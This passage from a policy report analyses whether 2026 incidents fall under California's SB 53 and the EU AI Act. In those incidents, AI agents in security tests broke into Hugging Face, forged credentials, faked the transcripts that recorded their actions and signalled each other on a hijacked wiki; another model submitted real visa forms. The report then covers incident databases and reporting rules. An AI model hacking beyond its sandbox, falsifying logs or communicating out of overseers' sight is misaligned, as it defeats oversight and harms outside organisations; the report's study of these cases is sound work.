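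| California, catastrophe | Not reportable: no sign of harm on that scale | Not reportable: no sign of harm on that scale |
| California, loss of control | Not reportable: no injury | Not reportable: no injury |
| California, deception | Arguable | Probably not reportable |

New York and Illinois would give the same answers as California for a similar event in 2027.

### Did the agents deceive their developer?

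Arnold and Llerena applied California's deception clause to the Hugging Face break-in in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They thought the agents might have used deception, but that one could also see the events as software trying every available means to complete a task.

METR's investigation strengthened the case for reporting. METR found that the agents had extensively researched how to fake, edit and delete the transcripts that recorded their actions. They developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful fakes, so a developer who relied on those transcripts to supervise the agents would have had a partly false record of what they did.

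According to OpenAI's report, agents also forged administrator credentials, and one of OpenAI's own systems accepted them. This may be another form of deception, because a forged credential is a false statement about who is asking for access, and it gets past a control.

There are good replies to both points. The agents faked transcripts to fool an automated scorer that they believed would check how they had got their answers. OpenAI had not built that check, and METR saw only small-scale fakes. It is hard to see how trying to fool a check that did not exist would subvert the company's monitoring. As for the credentials, almost every computer intrusion involves a stolen password or a forged token. If that were enough to make an intrusion "deceptive", the word would exclude hardly any intrusions.

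The agents must also have shown a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena think is the hardest element to prove. The break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. One could argue that any improvement in a model's abilities slightly raises the risk of disaster.

OpenAI's own description of the break-in would make it hard for the company to argue that the event revealed no material increase in risk. OpenAI called it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and "a critical shift in the security landscape". SB 53's list of catastrophic conduct includes both autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control. However, the clause seems to require that the deception itself reveal the increase in risk, and the most alarming part of this event was the hacking.

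The case for reporting now looks stronger than it did in July, but a court would probably hesitate to penalise a company under such an uncertain clause. California's officials read the clause narrowly. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the event "did not meet the threshold". The office reached that view before METR published the evidence about faked transcripts on August 26. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report each time an AI company is involved in a security breach.

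Anthropic's incidents fit the clause less well, because the company found no concealment. The malicious package could deceive people who downloaded it, but SB 53 covers only deception of the developer. The models also did not have to bypass a control to reach the internet, because Anthropic had mistakenly left the connection open.

This distinction makes sense if the purpose is to detect models that work against their developers. It is less useful for protecting everyone else, because a company whose systems an agent has entered will care little whether the agent was honest with its developer about it.

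### Does a test count?

SB 53 excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", such as a test of whether a model will lie to its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly, stating that it expressly covers the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability inside a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena conclude that it was not designed to produce an attack on a real company, and that the exclusion therefore arguably does not apply.

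The opposite reading is that a company that switches off safeguards and asks a model to hack has invited most of what follows, including tricks to get around obstacles. This argument has some merit when an agent attacks its practice target in an unexpected way, but it is much weaker once the agent is inside another company's servers.

The exclusion also appears only in the clause on deception, so the clause on loss of control would still have applied if an agent had escaped from a test and injured someone.

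The EU's AI Act appears not to cover the model responsible for most of the break-in. OpenAI said this was an internal research model that it never meant to release. TNW notes that the duties in Article 55 begin once a company places a model on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development that takes place before then.

But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, also took part. OpenAI's report describes one agent running on it that executed code on a Hugging Face server, and another that copied part of a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI would have to argue that a version with reduced safeguards was a different model from the one on sale, which seems a weak argument under a law that regulates the model rather than its settings. The exemption in Article 2(8) also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", though its drafters presumably had planned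 trials in mind.

California and the EU therefore leave different gaps. SB 53 covers models that a company never releases, but its threshold of harm is so high that few events will reach it. The European definition covers less extreme harm, but perhaps not when the model that caused it is unreleased. A company's most capable model is often one it has not released, so the gap in the European rules could grow.

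### Is unauthorised access harm?

Whether the event harmed anyone depends on whether a security breach counts as harm. The event did reach someone, since the agents got past OpenAI's last control and into another company's systems. Hugging Face had to replace credentials, strengthen its defences and bring in outside forensic specialists, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In patient-safety terms, this looks like a fairly mild harmful incident rather than a near miss.

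SB 53 partly reflects that idea. It defines property as "tangible or intangible", so lost data or code can count towards damage. But the total damage still has to exceed $1 billion, and four private collections of code seem very unlikely to come near that figure.

The break-ins might meet the European definition in two ways. The cost of cleaning up might count as "serious harm to property", although nobody has published a figure that would show whether it was serious. The clause on fundamental rights is more likely to apply, because EU law protects personal data as a fundamental right. The Commission would have a good argument that OpenAI's model had led to a breach if the rows that an agent copied into a public dataset described identifiable people in Europe, but almost no argument if they were test questions for other AI models.

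The Code of Practice avoids the question by treating a cybersecurity breach as its own type of event. The strongest case for a formal report is that OpenAI has signed the whole Code, its model caused a breach, and the five-day deadline therefore applied. The same argument applies to Anthropic's incidents to the extent that its models were already on the market and the company had accepted the Code's terms. But the Code exists to help companies comply with the Act, so a company could reasonably argue that a breach without serious harm is not a "serious incident".

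### Who had to report?

All these duties fall on the company that developed or provided the model, but OpenAI learned of its connection to the July intrusion only after Hugging Face had announced it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer and did not yet know of its own connection. Its staff found the connection on July 20, after an internal alert the day before, and the company told the public on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the attack until after someone had notified the FBI.

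California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. Even if the break-in had been reportable, OpenAI could have waited until about August 4 to report it, more than two weeks after Hugging Face announced it. Hugging Face had no duty to report under SB 53. It could have used the portal for developers and the public on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but SB 53 requires the office to review developers' reports and only permits it to review those from the public.

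A developer may also not see events that happen when outside evaluators test its models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The institute did not develop those models, so any reporting duty under SB 53 would fall on the developers, who might depend on the institute to tell them about the events.

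### What the authorities were told

An official quoted in Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each privately informed the European Commission before their incidents became public, and that both would provide more information. OpenAI would therefore have informed the Commission by July 21, within a day or so of linking its agents to the attack. That was soon enough to meet the Code's five-day deadline, if it applied. The official left open whether the Commission would need to follow up more formally.

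OpenAI did file an incident report with the Commission over a different event. In the spring, its agents had taken over a disused German wiki and posted about 18,000 messages there over two months, apparently to communicate with one another. They stole nothing, and outside researchers discovered the activity. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed the report in September but would not say when OpenAI had filed it. TNW notes that nobody has explained which obligation OpenAI was meeting. The company may have decided that it was safer to report the event even if it was unsure whether it had to, which would suggest that the AI Office's new power to fine companies has some effect even where the definition is unclear.

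In the United States, Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. OpenAI (2026) also committed to notifying the owners of other online services where its agents had used exposed credentials. The purpose of these contacts was to help people stop the attack or repair the damage, not to give a regulator a record to compare with later events.

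Nobody outside California's government can tell whether any developer has filed a report under SB 53. The reports are exempt from public records requests. The first anonymised summary is not due until January 1, 2027, and the Office of Emergency Services is only required to send it to the legislature and the governor. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

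The public knows far more about the Hugging Face break-in than a report under SB 53 would have contained, because OpenAI published a technical report and let METR's investigators examine more than a thousand transcripts. But the investigators had no legal right of access, and OpenAI chose the dates they could cover and excluded its own investigation and planned fixes from their scope. The conflict between accountability and learning also arose here. METR acknowledges that some of its editorial judgements were affected by its awareness that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

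California may have made voluntary disclosure riskier. Its attorney general sued OpenAI in November, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes accusations that the company made deceptive safety claims and developed models that could endanger the public. A state can have good reason to sue over such claims, but other companies will have noticed that publishing a detailed account of a failure does not prevent a lawsuit. None of these laws offers them protection comparable to what pilots get for reporting.

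### The warnings that no law covered

The laws also did not cover several events before the attack. According to OpenAI's report, agents left messages for one another in May, and an internal team saw some agents reach the internet without permission that month. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about one of the security tests, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level access to an internal system. The responders took the system offline, made repairs and let the tests resume on July 7. The activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in began the next day.

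OpenAI accepts that some of these early signals could have prompted a faster response. The compromise that responders found on July 5 is close to a typical near miss, because staff noticed a dangerous failure and stopped it that time. OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about the weakness on July 6. No AI law required OpenAI to tell a regulator about the weakness or how its agents had used it.

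A report might not have prevented the attack. A regulator with 15 days' notice and a short description would probably not have intervened by July 8, since OpenAI's own staff knew much more and did not see how serious the problem was. The earlier events in May are a better test of whether reporting could have helped, because they left about six weeks for somebody to ask why agents that were meant to be isolated were communicating with one another.

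Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 and the EU AI Act and found that neither law requires companies to report near misses or provides a way to combine related events that individually fall below the threshold. Both gaps matter for the 2026 break-ins, where the messages in May, the alarm in June and the compromised system in July each looked, on its own, like a technical problem that staff could fix.

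## What should a public AI incident database record?

AI laws required few if any reports of the 2026 break-ins, so anyone comparing such events with earlier ones has to rely on public databases. These databases differ in what they include and how they count it, so readers who take their totals at face value can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

### Where the entries come from

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in November 2020, depends on volunteers. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) count 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they come across, so the database partly reflects what a small group of people read.

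The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is almost entirely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. About ten a day count as incidents or hazards. The models classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. If one article describes an injury and two discuss only the danger, the monitor can therefore record a real incident as a hazard.

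The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has the broadest scope. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) object that it lists smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, which no AI application caused. Such an entry belongs in a database only if the database covers the AI industry's effects on people as well as failures of AI systems.

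The MIT AI Incident Tracker collects nothing itself. It uses language models to reclassify the AIID's entries.

| Database | Size | Harm that did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,460 incidents in Mengesha and colleagues' 2026 count | "Near harm" is an incident; other risks are "issues" |
| OECD monitor | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the same count | Recorded separately as hazards |
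| AIAAIC Repository | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024 | An event that "potentially causes harm" is an incident |
| MIT tracker | 1,600 incidents, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* | Follows the AI Incident Database |

The OECD's total is about six times the AIID's, but it does not necessarily represent six times as many events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and articles about the general problem, three cases remained. Duplicates occur partly because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so coverage of a later lawsuit may become a new entry.

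### Incident, issue and variant

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors using the guide ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They record incidents separately from reports, so ten articles about one crash count as one incident. By May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026).

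An event is near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, that is near harm, but if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually is not. Woodier's definition of a near miss similarly excludes events that automatic safeguards stopped. However, the guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and organisational procedures, so it is unclear whether a pharmacist who checks an AI tool's prescriptions counts as outside the system or part of it.

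The rules also handle no-harm incidents inconsistently. If a scammer uses a cloned voice to persuade someone to transfer money and a bank employee intervenes, the case counts as near harm, even though the scam reached its target. If a chatbot gives someone a wrong answer that the person does not rely on, editors usually treat it as an issue or an ordinary product error. Both failures got past the system's controls, so someone studying weak controls would want to find both.

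An *issue* is an alleged harm or near harm that has yet to occur or be detected. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the category because reports that did not qualify as incidents were accumulating. At least nine of these reports concerned face recognition at Israeli checkpoints, but none identified a Palestinian whom the system had mistaken for someone else. Classifying them as issues kept them in the database without claiming that a misidentification had occurred.

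The same paper considers what would happen if every misidentification became public. Editors could not investigate each one from scratch, so they would record later cases as *variants* of the first. A variant is a separate event that involves the same AI system and has similar causes and harm. Each variant gets a number linked to the original incident, so researchers can still cite it individually.

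### One fault and 400 fines

The number of incidents in a database can depend more on its counting rule than on what happened. Suppose an update makes a language model misread one line of a tax form. Two tax apps use the model, and 10,000 people get a wrong answer. Of these, 400 file incorrect returns and have to pay fines. Newspapers identify five of them, all users of the same app, and cover a lawsuit three months later.

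| What the database counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 10,000 |
| People who paid a fine | 400 |
| People whom a public source identifies | 5 |
| Apps with the fault | 2 |
| Underlying faults | 1 |
| AIID incidents, if editors use variants | 1, with 4 variants |
| OECD entries, if the lawsuit becomes a separate event | 2 |

If a newspaper had published only the estimate of 400 and no individual cases, editors following the AIID's rules would probably have classified the story as an issue, leaving the incident count at zero. If one of the five people had used the second app, editors would have to decide whether two apps built on one model are the same "system". If they decided the apps were different systems, that person's case would be a new incident rather than a variant.

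An engineer mainly needs the number of faults, while a regulator deciding on compensation needs the number of people affected. Neither figure can replace the other. If the developer's partial fix cut the fines from 400 to 40 the following year, a count of faults would show no improvement.

Real cases can be hard to divide into incidents and to date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could record the harm to each family as a separate incident or the whole scandal as a single incident. They also could not tell exactly when the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended for families whose children had gone into foster care.

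### Sorting by cause and by harm

Databases use several taxonomies, which mostly sort events by cause or by effect. The table applies four of them to the tax error.

| Taxonomy | What it sorts | The tax error |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures | The system's purpose, its technology and the technical cause of the failure | Question answering; a transformer model; cause uncertain |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
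| CSET AI Harm Taxonomy | Whether harm is tangible, whether it has occurred, and its type | Tangible, occurred, financial loss |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Seven domains of risk, with 24 subdomains | A system failure, from lack of capability or robustness |

CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Sidhu and colleagues group the MIT domain taxonomy with those that sort by harm, but it fits that group only loosely. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, points out that the taxonomy classifies risks and has no specific categories for physical injury or financial loss. In the tax example, a researcher using it would find the model's weakness but not the fines.

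Classifying incidents by cause requires facts that news reports rarely contain. Goals, Methods and Failures therefore lets the person coding an incident mark each label as "known" or "potential". Its technical categories can also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that a scheme based on the technology of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other".

A database can reasonably use both kinds of taxonomy, since they help answer different questions. The obstacle has been the labour of coding incidents. When Paeth and colleagues reviewed the AIID in 2024, it held more than 750 incidents, but people had coded only 214 with the CSET taxonomy and 188 with Goals, Methods and Failures.

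### Severity scores

Language models now do most of that work. In the version of the MIT tracker Mylius describes, a model summarises each incident and sorts it by risk, then rates the severity of ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, unequal treatment and invasion of privacy. Mylius separated the two steps because commentary in the original articles had been distorting the ratings. The scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, and a newer version of the tracker covers 13 kinds of harm. A 4 for privacy is not meant to be as bad as a 4 for physical harm, so adding scores across categories would be a mistake.

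Mylius's early spot checks suggested that the severity ratings of about 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points. On a five-point scale, a two-point error could mean that a minor harm is recorded as a grave one.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a later test in which two reviewers independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences to produce agreed answers. Before the discussion, their agreement on severity was only 0.31 on weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement. Several of the eight language models tested agreed with the final answers at least as well as the reviewers had initially agreed with each other.

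The result is encouraging about cost but is weak evidence of accuracy, because two people who agree this poorly set a low bar. The comparison also favours the models, because an agreed answer should contain fewer mistakes than one reviewer's first attempt. On a different task, assigning the EU AI Act's risk levels, four models did worse than chance until the researchers clarified the instructions. The researchers tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to others. The MIT team plans a larger study with incidents held back for checking.

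A model's classifications can also be consistent without being accurate. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the same classification 94% of the time when the researchers repeated the question, but a model that always misread "moderate" in the same way would score just as well.

### What the news leaves out

Before an event enters a news-based database, someone has to detect the harm, connect it to AI, record it and disclose it. The report must then reach an editor or a program that collects news, and the event must fit the database's definition. Mengesha and colleagues describe these six stages as a funnel whose losses multiply. If half of the events that reached each stage passed it, the database would contain fewer than 2% of all events.

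Some kinds of incident are more likely to go unrecorded than others. A shocking answer from an American chatbot is easy to publicise, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never attract a journalist or a lawsuit. A change in the mix of entries can also reflect changing news interest. About half of the incidents in the MIT tracker now involve systems that generate images, voices or video, partly because people misuse these tools and partly because a fake video is more newsworthy than a rejected loan application.

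Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, checked news-based data against mandatory reports, which is rarely possible. They compared the AIID's monthly count with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing driverless cars. The correlation was only 0.123, and allowing for delays in news coverage did not produce a convincing match. The AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months they compared, while California received as many as 22 collision reports in a month.

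When the researchers used each series to judge whether the problem was rare, growing or under control, the two judgements agreed barely more often than they would by chance (kappa 0.062). Some of the mismatch is probably because the AIID series included crashes outside California and Tesla cars under human supervision. But driverless cars attract more coverage than most AI systems, so the news probably doesn't track harms that get less coverage any better.

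OECD (2026) reports that the number of incidents in the OECD monitor is rising, but their share of all AI-related news events is stable. This suggests that much of the rise reflects growth in AI news. A stable share does not show that AI is as safe as before, because the amount of news about a technology is a poor measure of how much people use it.

### Separating use, danger and reporting

As with hospital reports, the total number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use a system, how often it causes harm and how often someone records the harm. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating the first two separately. An analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then uses public sources or expert estimates to compare the change in harm with the change in exposure, and can conclude that the evidence is too weak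 to answer the question.

In their main example, they estimate how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations where American users sought support. The first three rows below come from those estimates. The last two add the effect of reporting, based on their search of the AIID.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
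| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 times |
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID incidents per million harmful responses | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 times |

On these estimates, chatbot use tripled, the danger per conversation fell by 44%, and a harmful response became 3.6 times as likely to lead to an entry. Together, these changes account for the AIID's sixfold rise (3 × 0.56 × 3.6). Someone who saw only that rise might wrongly conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous. More people still received harmful responses in 2025, so the lower rate would not justify less attention from regulators.

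Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising while harm per use falls. They call a trend "escalating" if both rise, "concentrating" if exposure falls while harm per use rises, and "receding" if both fall. To reflect uncertainty, they repeated the calculation with many plausible values. The result was "mitigating" in 58.6% of runs, "escalating" in 9.8% and unclassifiable in the rest.

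Even that may be too confident, because the two estimates are not independent. The researchers estimated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of undesired responses that OpenAI had published for its own models. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from OpenAI's own test results, which the researchers applied to every chatbot that Americans use. OpenAI also ran that test on deliberately challenging conversations, so the share of undesired responses may be higher than in ordinary conversations. The example is more useful as an illustration of the calculation than as evidence of what happened.

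Abraham and colleagues borrow from disease surveillance instead. They adjust incident counts for reporting delays, usage and media attention, then have experts decide which of six phases a type of harm has reached. In order, the phases are no evidence of occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, a steady high level without effective controls, a lower level with controls, and rare occurrence with controls. Experts decide the phase because the statistics alone did not work well enough.

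The driverless car data again show why exposure, here miles driven, matters. The number of AIID incidents was nearly flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. That fall could be due to chance (p = 0.274), so the safest conclusion is that the data show no sign of rising danger per mile.

Nobody keeps a measure of deepfake use equivalent to miles driven. Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That number measures programmers' interest rather than how many deepfakes are made, since one person with one tool can make thousands of videos. Both methods therefore depend on usage data that companies mostly keep private, and neither can account for harms that nobody noticed.

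### Fields that patient safety suggests

The following design is an inference from the health evidence, and nobody has tested it on AI incidents. It records separately several facts that hospital systems have often merged.

*Actual and potential severity* need separate fields. England's harm grades leave out what could have happened, whereas Denmark's reporting duty includes it. Adding a second grade takes editors more time, and the MIT reviewers struggled to agree even about harm that had occurred. Editors could also imagine a catastrophe following almost any AI failure. They could limit speculation by following the American rule for medical devices and counting only harm that would be likely if the same malfunction recurred. The number of people affected should also have its own field, since health scales grade one patient at a time.

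Editors should also record *whether the failure reached anyone*. Without this field, a database would group failures that were caught in time with failures that reached someone but by luck did no harm, as the Institute of Medicine's definition of a near miss does. News articles often omit this information, so editors should be able to enter "unknown". Harm during development is the main case in which a failure does harm without reaching anyone, so editors should be able to record harm even when the answer on reach is "no".

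The record should include *how people detected the event and what stopped it*. Hospital forms that omit these details don't show whether luck or a reliable check prevented harm. For AI incidents, collecting this information would usually require the developer's help, and publishing the details could show attackers which safeguards are weak. Companies may also give their own controls too much credit. Editors could publish only a broad category, such as "person" or "automatic control", and name the source of the claim.

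*Certainty that AI was involved* should have at least three levels. Reports about AI-enabled medical devices often leave it unclear whether AI played a part. Under a yes-or-no rule, editors must either discard such events or claim more than the evidence supports. CSET's coding form for the AI Incident Database already allows "maybe" when it is unclear whether a system used AI. The drawback is that users must remember to filter out doubtful records, and a company could fairly complain about appearing in a public database on weak evidence. Hiding the company's name until the evidence improves would reduce that harm.

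*Links between repeated events* would help keep common failures visible after people stop noticing them, as hospital staff did. Each fault could have one record, with the separate occurrences attached. Editors would need to know which model and version was involved, but Agarwal and Nene found that neither the AIID nor the AIAAIC Repository had a field for the version. Grouping can also conceal the scale of a problem, as the hidden American reports on surgical staplers did, so the fault record should prominently show the number of known occurrences and let users open each one.

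*Exposure* is the hardest field to fill. Incident totals are hard to interpret without it, for AI as for hospitals. Exposure describes a system over a period, not a single event, so it belongs in a separate table linked to the incidents. Companies may refuse to share the figures or choose a flattering unit, such as messages rather than users. The table should include the unit, period and source, with the figure left blank where no credible number exists. Even good exposure data would not show how many incidents went unreported.

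### A minimum record and a fuller one

The WHO's experience suggests starting with a small record, since countries found it easier to agree on a few broad categories than on detailed ones. The minimum record below is meant for volunteer editors working from public sources. The fuller record would need information from developers or investigators.

| Field | Minimum record | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|
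| Event | Date, short description, sources | Timeline with the start, detection and end of the failure |
| System | Product, developer and deployer | Model version, permissions and safeguards in use |
| Actual harm | Type, severity and number of people affected | Separate grades for each type of harm, with their duration |
| Potential severity | Would a repeat be likely to kill or seriously injure someone? | A graded scale, with the reasoning |
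| Reach | Yes, no or unknown | Whether it reached a person, a decision or another system |
| Detection and stopping | Person, automatic control, luck, nothing or unknown | How long detection took and which controls failed |
| AI involvement | Established, probable or possible | Evidence for each suspected cause |
| Repeats | Link to a fault record | Number of known occurrences and affected deployments |
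| Exposure | None | Use by system and month, with unit and source |

The minimum record omits exposure because volunteers would mostly have to guess it, and an inaccurate denominator can mislead readers more than a missing one. It includes potential severity only as a yes-or-no question, which should be easier to answer consistently than a five-point scale.

Two editors could test at low cost whether the minimum record is realistic by independently filling it in for the same 200 AIID incidents. If they usually answered "unknown" about what stopped an event, that field should move to the fuller record. If they often disagreed about potential severity, the question would need clearer wording before anyone used a language model to answer it for the whole database.

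## What should a mandatory AI reporting rule require?

Public databases can record only what somebody discloses, so most of the details an investigator would want stay inside companies unless a law requires companies to disclose them, and few laws do. Schwab and colleagues mapped AI governance in twenty jurisdictions and found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of serious incident reporting, against 78 confirmed absences. Australia and the United Kingdom each have more than 40 provisions on the subjects the study covered, but only two on reporting.

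*Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad federal duty in the United States to disclose dangerous model behaviour. Companies decide for themselves how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). That may change, as *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and that it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process.

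Hoefer also describes an event that makes a good test of any definition. Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. In the WHO's terms this looks like a no-harm incident, because the model's actions reached a live government system.

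### What the published proposals rest on

The Georgetown research centre CSET proposed the widest reporting duty. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends three channels with a common format: mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and "citizen" reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. CSET based its argument on other industries, finding that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare, while transport had investigation boards whose findings were used in safety measures.

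A year later, *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposed mandatory reporting of near misses. It defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not, either by chance or because something intercepted it. This definition includes no-harm incidents, such as a driverless car running a stop sign at an empty junction. Dixon and Frase argue that near misses differ from harmful incidents only in outcome, and can reveal new risks and the conditions that prevented harm. Hazards would go to the voluntary channel. Dixon and Frase warn that reports of general issues and risks could overwhelm the system, but near-miss reports could overwhelm it too, since the proposal sets no minimum severity. They expect regulators to refine the scope once data are available.

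Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, don't recommend a single rule. They compare reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They use seven dimensions:

- the goal, which may be learning or accountability;
- who sends the reports and who receives them;
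- whether the incidents concern safety, security or rights;
- how far the danger has developed, from a hazard to actual harm;
- whether reporting is mandatory;
- who knows the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does with the report.

Mandatory reporting in these industries generally covers severe harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. This is evidence that regulators have found the division workable, but it doesn't show that the division prevents the most harm.

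*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. They cover whether AI was a cause, whether the case is in scope, whether it belongs to a short list of emergencies, whether it is part of a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders, whether it does irreversible harm in other countries, and whether a near miss exposed a weakness that others share. The emergencies are help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over an AI system. These trigger escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. This approach follows the International Health Regulations, which require a country to notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox.

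When the researchers applied their criteria to ten real cases, five qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert, and three for neither. Because the same team wrote and applied the criteria, the exercise is better for finding gaps in the wording than for estimating how many incidents a regulator would miss.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have developers write a "national security case" for each system and report events that weaken a claim in it. This trigger is more flexible because it would adapt to each system, but a company that made few claims in its case would rarely have to report.

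The experts who advised California in 2025 wanted the reporting duty to start narrow. They also suggested that developers could be exempt from some mandatory reporting if they tested their models thoroughly before release and published a summary. That idea looks weaker now because the 2026 break-ins happened during tests.

The main disagreement is about who judges whether an event was dangerous. Legislators can do it in advance by writing a list, or the company can do it when the event happens. The four options below differ on this. Their wording is illustrative, and a real statute would need longer definitions.

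### Reporting only serious harm

> A developer must report any event in which its AI system caused or contributed to a death, a serious injury, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

This is close to the EU's definition without the clause on fundamental rights, and it covers far more than California's catastrophe clause. A large developer might file a handful of reports a year. The rule would not cover the visa applications or any near misses, and it would cover the Hugging Face break-in only if the clean-up counted as serious damage.

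A company could evade a mandatory reporting rule by disputing the cause or the seriousness of the harm. Wei and Heim report that when it was unclear which defect documents car manufacturers had to give NHTSA, they denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers and said the problems had nothing to do with safety. One manufacturer later recalled its cars over the same problems.

The rule places little burden on companies and regulators, but its main drawback is that people get hurt before the regulator learns that anything is wrong.

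### Adding a list of precursors

> A developer shall also report any of these events, whether or not harm resulted:
> - its model entered, or sent data to, a computer system it was not authorised to use;
> - its model disabled, evaded or falsified a safeguard, log or monitor;
> - its model kept acting after staff tried to stop it;
> - someone copied or altered the model's weights without permission;
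> - its model gave a user substantial help towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
>
> This duty applies during tests, except to systems the developer built as test targets.

Gomez and colleagues give three conditions for requiring action before harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. The same conditions can be used to decide whether to add an item to the list. The list's third item describes conduct instead of using the phrase "loss of control" because RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* still calls on governments and developers to agree on a definition.

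The list would cover the visa applications, the break-in at Hugging Face and the compromise of OpenAI's internal system a few days earlier. The number of reports would depend heavily on the list's second item, because a coding agent that rephrases a blocked command has arguably evaded a safeguard, and agents might do this thousands of times a day. Without a way to report such events in bulk, the list could produce more paperwork than any other option.

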